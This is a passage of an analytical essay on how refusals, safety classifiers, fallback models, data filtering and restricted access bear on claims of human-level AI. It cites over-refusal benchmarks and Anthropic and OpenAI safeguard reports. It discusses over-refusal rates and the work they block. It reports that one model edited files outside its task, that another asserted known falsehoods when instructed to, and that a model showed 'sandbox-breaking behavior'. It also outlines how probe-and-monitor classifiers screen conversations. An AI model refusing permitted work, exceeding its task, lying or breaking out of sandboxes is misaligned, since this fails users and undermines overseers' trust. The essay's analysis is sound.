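| Bank adviser | No penalty | Failure | Depends on whether the professional must follow the bank's rules |
| Contract model | No penalty | Failure | Failure |

If only ability counts, refusals don't affect whether a system is human-level. The best argument for this rule is that we separate skill from willingness in people. A doctor who declines a request still knows as much about medicines as she did before. It would also be strange if a company could make its model less intelligent by switching on a filter and restore its intelligence by switching the filter off.

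This rule looks too generous when applied to the contract model. The developer could call the model human-level at drafting contracts even though no customer had ever received one. Without elicitation results, a developer could claim any ability and explain each missing demonstration as a refusal. The claim is credible only if evaluators, preferably ones who don't work for the developer, have gotten the model to do the task, and even then customers couldn't get a contract from it.

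If only behaviour through the interface counts, every refusal is a failure. This fits an operational definition well, because the tester asks for work and judges what comes back. Users often can't tell whether a model is unwilling or unable. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) counts as refusals some replies in which a model claimed to be unable to do something, such as access internal documents, and infers that the real reason was policy. That inference is uncertain without access to the model's internal states, and a user has even less evidence.

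*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) also defines capability by behaviour, as a model's stable pattern of performance across groups of similar tasks. One failure proves little under this definition, because the question may have been ambiguous or the model may have made a chance error. A service could therefore decline one eviction notice and still have the capability, but not if it declined every one.

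The doctor is a problem for the behavioural rule. She fails because she refused her patient's request for a painkiller, while a doctor who prescribed whatever people wanted would pass. A machine could likewise raise its score by forging references. Comparing the machine with a person helps a little, since a good doctor would also decline and the two would tie. But an unscrupulous doctor would beat a careful machine, so the result would depend on which doctor took part.

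Using a competent professional as the standard solves this. The machine loses no marks for refusing to forge a reference, but it loses marks for refusing to draft the landlord's notice, because a solicitor would draft it. The standard also guards against what *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Requiring a machine never to refuse would be an example, because good professionals refuse some requests.

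Professionals can also accept a task on conditions. If a stranger asks a security consultant to break into a company's network, the consultant can ask for the company's written permission and do the work once they have it. An AI service that refuses outright, and gives the stranger no way to prove permission, has done worse than the consultant. Its provider may still have good reasons for the policy, since it deals with far more strangers than any consultant does.

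The bank adviser is the hardest case for the professional standard. Any competent professional at that bank would also refuse, so if the comparison includes the bank's rules, her refusal doesn't count against her. But then an AI company could excuse any refusal by writing a rule. It could forbid its service to do legal, medical or financial work and still call it human-level, because an obedient employee would also refuse. If the comparison leaves out the bank's rules, the adviser fails because of the bank's decision, which has nothing to do with her skill.

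For a claim about what users get, it is better to compare the service with a person who isn't bound by the provider's rules. A bank's customer can go to an independent adviser, so a service has to match that adviser to win the customer's business. For a claim about the model alone, the provider's rules don't matter, as long as there is good evidence from tests with safeguards off. The same network could therefore support a claim of human-level ability even if the service built on it did not.

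Professionals also disagree about what they would do. Some doctors prescribe sleeping pills that others would withhold, and work that is routine for a lawyer in one country may be illegal in another. A tester could show each refused request to several professionals and count the refusal as a failure only if most of them would have done the work. The machine's score would then depend partly on which professionals the tester asked.

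## How much do refusals and removed capabilities take away from ordinary users?

For most office work, refusals take very little away from users of the leading AI services. Someone who tests computer security for a living can lose most of the best model's advantage over an older one, and a virologist may not be able to use the best model for her main work at all. An average refusal rate hides these differences, because it depends on how many users do each kind of work.

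### Four ways to restrict a model

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and later in training can teach the model to decline certain requests. Once the model is in use, a safeguard classifier can block a request or an answer. The service may then "fall back" by handing the blocked request to a weaker model.

Suppose a nurse asks a service to explain a patient's blood test, and the developer has restricted biology too broadly.

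| Restriction | What the nurse might get | What the developer must do to lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Material left out of training | A vague or wrong answer | Train the model on the missing material |
| Refusal learned in training | A polite "no" from the model | Train the model further |
| Classifier | A notice that the service blocked the request | Adjust the classifier or switch it off |
| Fallback | An answer from a weaker model | Adjust the classifier or switch it off |

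Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how the company screens for cyberattacks. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations and helps decide which to block. Because the checks also cover files, search results and the service's memory of earlier conversations, Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can trigger a block. An accountant could be blocked after uploading a folder that happens to contain a report on a data breach.

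If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier stops will be harmless. If 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will stop 99 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. About 91% of the requests it stops are harmless, although 99% of all harmless requests get through.

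Developers can also choose to block more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" that makes dangerous requests less likely to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

### What over-refusal tests measure

Researchers began to measure over-refusal systematically when early chatbots turned down requests because of a single alarming word. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating AI output, gives the example "kill a process", which means to stop a computer program. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by answering everything. In their tests, Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions,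 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright, while GPT-4 refused far fewer.

XSTest is small because its prompts were written by hand. *OR-Bench* (2024) used language models to turn harmful requests into 80,000 harmless prompts that still sound suspicious. It also includes a harder subset of 1,000 prompts, and 600 toxic prompts as a control. Across 32 models, those that rejected more of the toxic prompts generally rejected more of the harmless ones too. The paper also calls refusal a "false binary", because a model can often help with part of a request and leave out the harmful part.

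*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces a set of 580 prompts, scored to separate full refusals from partial ones, and a companion set of conversations with several turns. In longer conversations, a model may have to remember an innocent explanation that the user gave earlier. XSTest may have become too easy for the best models, according to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025).

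By 2026, the rates Anthropic published for how often its models refused harmless requests had fallen close to zero. The company tests the models on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in seven languages and 16 areas of its usage policy.

| Model | Refused with no standing instructions | Refused on the Claude.ai website |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
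| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |

The website adds standing safety instructions to each conversation. With them, Fable 5.1 refuses about one harmless request in 300, and its share of harmless responses to harmful requests rises from 94.7% to 99.5%. The instructions therefore prevent a good deal of harm while inconveniencing other users only slightly.

However, Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers that it uses in its products. The zero for Fable 5.1 therefore means only that the model itself hardly ever over-refuses. For Fable, the classifiers block many more requests than the model refuses.

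### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and their 5.1 versions on 1 September. In each pair, Fable and Mythos are the same trained network with different safeguards, so any difference in their results comes from the safeguards or from chance. Fable is for the general public, and Mythos is for vetted people and organisations. The comparison can't measure what training removed, because both models would lack any fact that Anthropic had left out of the training data.

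The pair differ mainly on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups and describes how Fable 5's classifiers should treat each.

| Group | Examples | Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of a water supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems with permission), writing exploits | Block |
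| Low-risk dual use | Listing a company's public servers, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing security updates | Allow, apart from mistakes |

"Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders need the skill. Anthropic acknowledges that work in the high-risk group is part of security professionals' daily jobs. Whether such work is legitimate depends on who does it and with whose permission, which a classifier usually can't check. Fable 5.1 is somewhat more permissive and lets anyone look for flaws in source code. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code.

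When the classifiers flag a security request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. The classifiers fired so consistently in Anthropic's security tests that the company considers Fable 5.1 "nearly identical" to Opus 4.8 on such tasks. This is a large loss of capability. In a test on already-patched Firefox flaws, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 98% of attempts, while Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, did so in 52%.

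At launch, Fable 5 handed most biology requests to another model. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Patients should now be able to ask Fable 5 about lab results, and students about cells. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic wrote that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

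Researchers may lose less than that suggests, because Opus 5 is a strong substitute. On Anthropic's organic chemistry test, Mythos 5.1 scored 69.2% and Opus 5 scored 65.7%. The gap was wider on finding errors in laboratory protocols, where Mythos 5.1 scored 70.2% and Opus 5 scored 61.1%. But Opus 5 scored higher on a set of biological puzzles that human experts had failed to solve, with 51.8% against 44.1%. These comparisons hold only if Opus 5's own safeguards let it answer.

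### How often an ordinary session changes hands

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said that less than 5% of sessions on average involved any fallback. This figure includes requests that the company meant to block, so it isn't a false-positive rate.

We can estimate what a fallback costs. Let f be the share of requests that the service hands over, s the stronger model's success rate on those requests and w the weaker model's. Fallback then lowers the user's overall success rate by

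f(s − w),

while an outright refusal would lower it by f × s. Suppose the stronger model succeeds 80% of the time and the weaker one 70%. If the service hands over 5% of requests, the user loses half a percentage point with fallback and four points with refusals. For a specialist who has 90% of her requests handed over, the losses are nine points and 72 points.

An average of 5% can therefore mean that 5% of users have every session interrupted and the rest have none, or that everyone has one session in 20 interrupted. Fable is probably closer to the first case, because its classifiers respond to particular subjects. They cover security, biology, a narrow set of tasks in building advanced AI, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. People who never work on these subjects should see few fallbacks, except when a classifier makes a mistake.

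Even ordinary users may notice interruptions in long jobs. Anthropic had teams of AI agents rebuild computer programs with Fable 5.1's classifiers on and Opus 5 as the fallback model. Opus 5 completed at least one turn in 72% of the runs but under 1% of all turns. Small risks add up over many turns. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of fallback, a run of 127 turns would have at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^127 ≈ 72%. A weaker model that takes over for one turn may do no harm, or it may make a mistake that later turns build on.

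### Whose score is it?

Fallback also makes benchmark results harder to interpret, because the same question can get an answer in one product and a refusal in another. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects independent tests of Fable 5 from around its June launch, before the biology update. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 took over flagged prompts automatically. Testers who connected their own software got a refusal unless they had switched the fallback on.

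The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with Opus 4.8's answers included and one with every refusal counted as a failure.

| Test | With fallback | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (a range of economically useful tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Refusals lowered the Vals Index score by less than a quarter of a percentage point, which is good evidence that they hardly affect ordinary professional work. Opus 4.8, as the fallback, supplied the correct answer to nearly 38% of the science questions (93.18 − 55.56). The 93% is a fair estimate of what a user with fallback would get, but it isn't Fable 5's own score.

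Other testers recorded fallback or refusal on about 8% of the tasks in a general index by the company Artificial Analysis and about 35% of the professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Both rates exceed Anthropic's 5%, probably because the tests include more hard science than most people ask a chatbot about. These rates would be poor estimates for an office worker and too low for a microbiologist.

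On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that it did alone, slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 23.8%. With the interrupted tasks included, the rates were 22.0% for Fable 5 and 24.0% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's two figures cover different sets of tasks, so the 0.8-point difference between them doesn't measure how much the interruptions lowered its pass rate.

Comparing Fable with Mythos on the same tasks is more informative. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and science tasks done by typing commands, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The five-point difference is about twice its margin of statistical error, so it is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. This isn't a security benchmark, so people in neighbouring technical fields can lose some capability too. Fable 5.1 still beat Opus 5, which scored 52.3%.

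Medical work seems to be much less affected. On HealthBench Professional, which uses conversations written by physicians, Fable 5.1 scored 74.2% with its classifiers on and Opus 5 as the substitute, compared with 73.4% for Opus 5 alone. Without a result for Mythos 5.1, we can't tell exactly how much the classifiers lowered Fable's score, but it did not fall below that of Opus 5.

### What the public Astra won't do

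OpenAI restricts the public version of GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. The model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful security requests more reliably. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version will review code for security problems and fix them, but it won't write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw is real. Defenders use these programs to persuade a client that a flaw is urgent or to check that a repair has worked.

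Only a group of vetted testers can use Astra's full capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The owner of an online shop can have Astra review her code, but a consultant outside the group can't use it to prove that someone could break into the shop.

Figures for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, help to show which kind of safeguard does most of the restricting. OpenAI measures how often its models respond to advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login. The Next Web reported these rates:

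| Version | Share of advanced security requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders, without system-level guardrails | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, for more closely controlled work | 95.0% |

Removing the guardrails around Sol raised the rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the remaining refusals came from the model's own training. To get past 2%, OpenAI had to train a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also trained that model to do some security tasks better, so the jump to 95% doesn't prove that Sol already had all the necessary skill. The rate counts responses and doesn't measure their quality.

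Sol's low rate does not apply to all defensive work. OpenAI says removing the guardrails helps defenders respond to incidents, manage known flaws and assess systems. The test used different requests, so vetted defenders could gain much more in their daily work than half a point suggests.

### Knowledge left out of training

Classifiers and most refusal training leave the model's knowledge intact, while filtering the training data keeps the model from acquiring that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, after automated filters had removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

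The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects. This effect lasted through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on such material, more than ten times as long as with earlier methods applied after the main training. The researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone gave it that information, so the researchers recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

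Anthropic reported a similar experiment in August 2025. Filtering removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on questions about weapons of mass destruction, without a noticeable loss on general knowledge or programming. On a test with four choices per question, where guessing scores 25%, a model that scored 34% before filtering would score 31% after it.

These results suggest that a developer can remove a dangerous subject without making a model worse at bookkeeping or translation. But they cover only "unrelated abilities", so they are less reassuring for a toxicologist, who needs legitimate knowledge close to the removed material. The models were also far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. A larger model might infer some of the missing facts from what remains, or it might lose abilities that the tests on small models were too easy to measure.

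Filtering is the hardest restriction for an ordinary user to notice, because a model with a gap in its knowledge may simply give a poor answer. The nurse knows to look elsewhere after a refusal, and Anthropic says it informs users when a weaker model takes over.

### Side effects and regressions

Safety training might also make a model worse at tasks that have nothing to do with safety, an effect researchers call an "alignment tax". OpenAI found this effect in 2022, when it used people's ratings of GPT-3's answers to train the model to follow instructions. The resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse on some standard tests of reading and translation. The researchers removed most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text into the new training.

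A year later, OpenAI gave GPT-4 a collection of exams before and after similar training. Its average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Both comparisons are old, and in both the training taught helpfulness as well as refusal, so neither isolates the effect of refusals. They suggest that the loss of capability can be small when developers look for it.

New versions can also be worse than old ones for other reasons. Fable 5.1 beats Fable 5 on most of Anthropic's tests, but its best score on the main version of FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, is 50.9%, against 53.5% for Fable 5. Anthropic attributes the lower score to unrequested changes. At high effort, Fable 5.1 sometimes edits files outside the task, and any such edit counts as a failure on the benchmark. Its success on the task itself keeps rising with effort. The change is a regression for users who don't want the extra edits,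 probably including a client who has to review every changed line.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are also worse at staying honest under pressure, which matters to anyone who relies on their answers. In one test, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to assert something it had identified as false when its standing instructions called for it. Anthropic's examples include the claim that astronauts never landed on the moon. Companies that build services on the model write those instructions, and their customers may never see them.

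A service can get better or worse even when the model stays the same, so a test result for Fable 5 is incomplete without a date. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July after a suspension, it added a classifier to block a reported way around the model's safeguards. The company acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The biology update in August made the same model more useful to nurses and students. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer mistaken blocks on defensive coding than for Fable 5, but more than for Opus 5.

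### The developers' reasons and the professionals' complaints

Developers defend broad restrictions by arguing that a harmful request can look exactly like a useful one. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines must grow the germ they want to protect people against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked every request about growing germs or isolating venom would hinder both kinds of research, and one that allowed them all could help someone make a weapon.

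A mistaken block wastes a researcher's time, while Anthropic thinks a mistaken answer in biology could contribute to a catastrophe. The company could have held Fable 5 back until its classifiers were more precise, but it estimates that this would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It chose instead to release the model with almost all of biology blocked, so that users in other fields would not have to wait.

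Refusals and removed capabilities often hinder the people whose work developers most want to support. Many cyber defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI accepts that its limits on Astra will prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix weaknesses, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. These limits do not slow attackers who use other tools, which is a serious objection when defenders have to find and repair flaws before someone exploits them.

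Vetting partly addresses the complaint, but it suits large organisations better than freelancers or students. OpenAI's programme for security work is for "qualified" enterprise customers and practitioners, who must own the systems they test or have explicit permission to test them. Some of the lost ability is also available in a narrower form. Any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, a product powered by Mythos 5.1 that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs.

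In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi calls Fable's safeguards overeager and mentions that users couldn't ask Fable about its own model card. But he argues that the public's alternative was Opus, not Mythos. Without the safeguards, he says, Anthropic would not have released the model widely, and people would have used Opus for everything instead of for about 5% of their requests.

This is a good defence of releasing Fable, because nearly everyone gained something and nobody had to give up Opus. It doesn't help a drug designer who wants to know whether the service can do a colleague's work. She has to judge the service by the answers she gets, and for her main tasks those come from Opus 5.

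## Must human-level AI be available to the public?

The drug designer can find out how good Fable 5 is at her work because Anthropic sells it to her. She couldn't do that with the model behind 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026, because nobody outside the company could use it.

A model that the public can't use could count as human-level if the claim is only that a human-level system exists somewhere. That claim still needs evidence that outsiders have reason to trust, and releasing the model is the easiest way to provide it. If the claim is that ordinary users, meaning members of the public on standard terms, can use a human-level system, then the model must be released on terms they can meet.

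### What forecasters have required

A question on Manifold asks in which year AI will reach human level at mental work. The system doesn't have to be public, but the question's author warns that "we won't just believe Sam Altman [OpenAI's chief executive] or whoever" and plans to err on the side of disbelief. Under the question's rules, a system that is both slower and more expensive than a person hired at market rates does not count. A system that is cheaper but slower, or faster but more expensive, can count if it would commonly make sense to use it instead of hiring someone.

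Other Manifold questions have different requirements. *Will we get AGI before 2028?* requires that someone create the system and announce it publicly. *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* requires a system that scores above 95% on the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues and is open to customers outside the developer. A model that only vetted companies could buy would meet the access requirement, despite the word "released" in the title.

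The proposed rules of the *IMO Grand Challenge* are much stricter. The challenge is to build an AI that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. The AI must be open-source, easy to reproduce and public before the first day of the contest. It gets the same time as a human contestant, 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, but can use any amount of computing power. A public system could therefore qualify even if it was very expensive to run. The first Manifold question would accept a secret system if it was cheap or fast enough.

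Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, objected to the open-source rule. In 2021, he and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano looked for a prediction they disagreed on and chose whether an AI would win IMO gold by the end of 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records their final positions, with Christiano putting the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky putting it above 16%. Yudkowsky called the open-source rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" because it could make the prediction fail even if the capability existed. He stood by his figure for the capability without the open-source requirement.

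The distinction between public and private models mattered in July 2025, when OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*, the company did not expect to release anything that good at mathematics for several months. A private model could not win the Grand Challenge, which also requires proofs that a computer can check. But Christiano's bet required only that someone had built the system before the contest. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market tied to the bet, resolved to "yes" that December with his agreement.

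*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes another wager. The bettor took the conditions from a Metaculus question, but dropped the open-source condition and added a strong preference for the winning system to be closed.

Yudkowsky was right about questions of capability. A company may keep a model private for commercial, legal or safety reasons, and none of these reasons affects whether the model can solve the problems. But if forecasters drop the release condition, they need another way to find out what the model did.

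### Why outsiders want to check

One trader gave the case for the open-source rule in the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*. Without it, the public would probably just be taking the developer's word. The traders also worried that a developer could try many versions of a system until one qualified by chance. If each version had an independent 10% chance of a gold medal, the chance that at least one of 20 versions would win is

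1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

Publishing one version before the contest prevents this. It also proves that the system did not train on the problems, which are online once the contest ends.

Developers could get some of these benefits without releasing the model. Before the test, they could give a third party a digital fingerprint of the model, which would reveal any later change, and then let outside examiners run the test. The examiners would see failures as well as successes, but only on the tasks and days the developer had agreed to. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence allows models with restricted or no public access into its contest for AI models, but each organisation can enter at most three models, only one of which can be internal (IOAI, 2026).

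OpenAI's 722 manuscripts show how much outsiders can learn about a model they can't use. Mathematics is a favourable case, because a reader can check a proof without knowing where it came from. OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had also published versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. Readers don't have to trust OpenAI to accept those results. Others need expert review, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that mathematicians had not yet independently verified many of them.

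Even a correct proof doesn't show how often the model fails. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results that the company judged significant enough. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, about 9% of the number of problems. This percentage isn't a success rate, because one family may answer several problems and OpenAI may have left out correct but minor answers. IBTimes Australia reported that OpenAI had not named the model or published its prompts.

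Bookkeeping and legal advice have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. To judge whether a machine does these jobs as well as a person, outsiders have to see its work on many ordinary assignments, including the ones that went badly. Access therefore matters more for a claim about remote work in general than for a claim about mathematics.

People also care about availability because they want to know how AI will affect society, and an employer can't replace a clerk with a model that nobody sells. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's results with an announcement from Meta a few days earlier. Meta's model Muse Spark had helped mathematicians, working in an ordinary chat window, write six papers that solved five open problems. Other mathematicians with access to that window could try their own problems,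 but to benefit from OpenAI's model they had to hope that the company would choose a problem they cared about.

### A secret system still matters

The OpenAI model affected people who couldn't use it, since mathematicians suddenly had hundreds of papers to check. A company could use a human-level system for its own research or programming for months before any customer saw it. This would affect competitors, and it might affect workers the company no longer needed to hire.

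The strongest reason not to require public availability is that companies may withhold the systems that matter most. One trader on the IMO market argued that if people saw a gold-medal AI as a close precursor to powerful AGI, its maker might keep it secret for longer. If a company had human-level AI but considered it too valuable or too dangerous to sell, a forecaster who counted only public systems would report that it had not arrived.

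It is hard to predict how long a human-level system would take to become affordable once it existed. AI Impacts points out that an early system could be much slower than a person as well as more expensive, so even with a forecast of falling hardware prices, we can infer little about the delay. Recent prices have fallen quickly. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, cost $6.24 per task on Artificial Analysis's general index. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI launched eleven weeks later, on 17 November, had about the same score for $1.01 per task, roughly a sixth of the price.

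If this pace continued, a public system too expensive for ordinary users might soon become affordable. No such trend applies to a system its owner has decided not to release.

### Ways a model can be out of reach

Even if three models from late 2026 were human-level and there was good evidence for it, whether they met the definition would depend on its availability clause.

| What the clause requires | Model behind the 722 manuscripts | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
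|---|---|---|---|
| The system exists | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Some outside customers can buy it | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
| The general public can buy it | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Anyone can download it | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Laboratories regularly report results from models they have not released. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) described running an internal model on ten research-level problems set by outside mathematicians. In October the company said it was "working to responsibly release" the model behind the 722 manuscripts, but gave no date.

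Some models never reach the public. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The company released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, on 29 September, but customers did not get a better Astra until version 6.2 in November.

Other models go only to selected partners. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and it still restricts the Mythos line. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. Everyone else gets Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's safeguards produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1's in Anthropic's early testing.

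Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at first. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three more Gemini 4 models, with published prices, that Google had added by 18 November. A company can thus sell some models in a family while withholding another from the public, so anyone making a claim about "Gemini 4" has to specify the model.

GPT-6 Astra reached users in stages. On 1 August, Willison (2026) wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI had used an internal version on ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, followed by paying ChatGPT subscribers. On 7 October OpenAI announced "GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone", a worldwide release in ChatGPT. By then GPT-6 was a family that included the cheaper Sol and Luna, and OpenAI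 did not promise Astra to everyone in the short announcement. Someone could have dated the arrival of the same abilities to August, September or October, depending on which stage they counted.

Access can also end after a launch, as it did when Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, attributes the withdrawal of the Fable and Mythos models to government directives. If Fable 5 had been the only human-level system on sale, the public would have had access to one in early June, lost it during the suspension and regained it in July, even though the system existed throughout.

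Companies eventually retire old models too. A provider can remove a model from its chat app, where most of the app's users would lose it, but keep it available to developers who connect their own software. TecAdmin lists the retirement date for Fable 5.2 as no earlier than 9 November 2027. A business that builds its bookkeeping around the model can count on it for about a year, unless there is another suspension.

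### What a user gets for the money

Developers usually pay for each token of text, at one rate for what the model reads and a higher one for what it writes. Suppose a job requires the model to read 200,000 tokens and write 50,000. At $8 per million tokens in and $40 per million out, it costs

0.2 × $8 + 0.05 × $40 = $3.60.

The table applies the same sum to models that companies launched in November 2026.

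| Model | Who can buy it | Price per million tokens, in / out | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | $8 / $40 | $3.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The public | $8 / $40 | $3.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | The public | $16 / $80 | $7.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | The public | $8 / $40 | $3.60 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | The public | $2 / $10 | $0.90 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | The public, with a free tier | $1.50 / $7.50 | $0.68 |

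A freelancer who can't get Mythos lacks an organisation that Anthropic will approve. Price isn't the obstacle, because Mythos costs the same as Fable.

The price per token is a poor guide to the price of finished work, because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same task. Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same token prices. Yet IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that Astra cost about 5% as much per task as Fable on Agents' Last Exam, and scored 5.5 points higher with partial credit. Fable presumably used many times more tokens.

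The comparison tested the two models under slightly different conditions. OpenAI ran Astra at a reasoning setting called "xhigh" and compared it with Fable at its maximum setting. Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model had taken over. When Artificial Analysis ran both models at their highest settings, Fable scored 65 points and Astra scored 62.

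Settings like these control how much a model reasons before it answers, and more reasoning costs more. On the same index, at top settings, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 per task and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 at $4.00. A user with $200 could run about 198 such tasks with Sol or 50 with Astra. Astra therefore costs about four times as much for five more points, which is worth it for a merger contract but not for a birthday invitation. Someone who uses a lower setting to save money shouldn't expect the published score from either model.

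The most impressive results can take far larger budgets. OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each of the ten mathematical problems in August, at GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices. According to Willison, Anthropic had spent $100,000 on tokens when it used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography. He also notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If one in ten attempts succeeded at $2,000 per attempt, the average cost of a solution would be $20,000.

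Failed attempts also need to be counted for the 722 manuscripts. OpenAI reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts took as long, the total was about 4,000 × 3 = 12,000 hours, or roughly 32 hours for each of the 372 families of results. That is still not an excessive amount of computing, so the main obstacle to public access to this model was OpenAI's decision not to release it.

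Most people pay a monthly fee for limited usage instead of a price per token. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* includes "get more done within your usage limits" among its selling points. Suppose a bookkeeper has 60 jobs a month, and her plan covers 40 of them. If the model does 90% of its jobs well, she gets 36 good results, or 60% of what she needs. A tester without a limit would report 90%. She could buy more usage, but then the comparison with a human assistant has to include the higher price.

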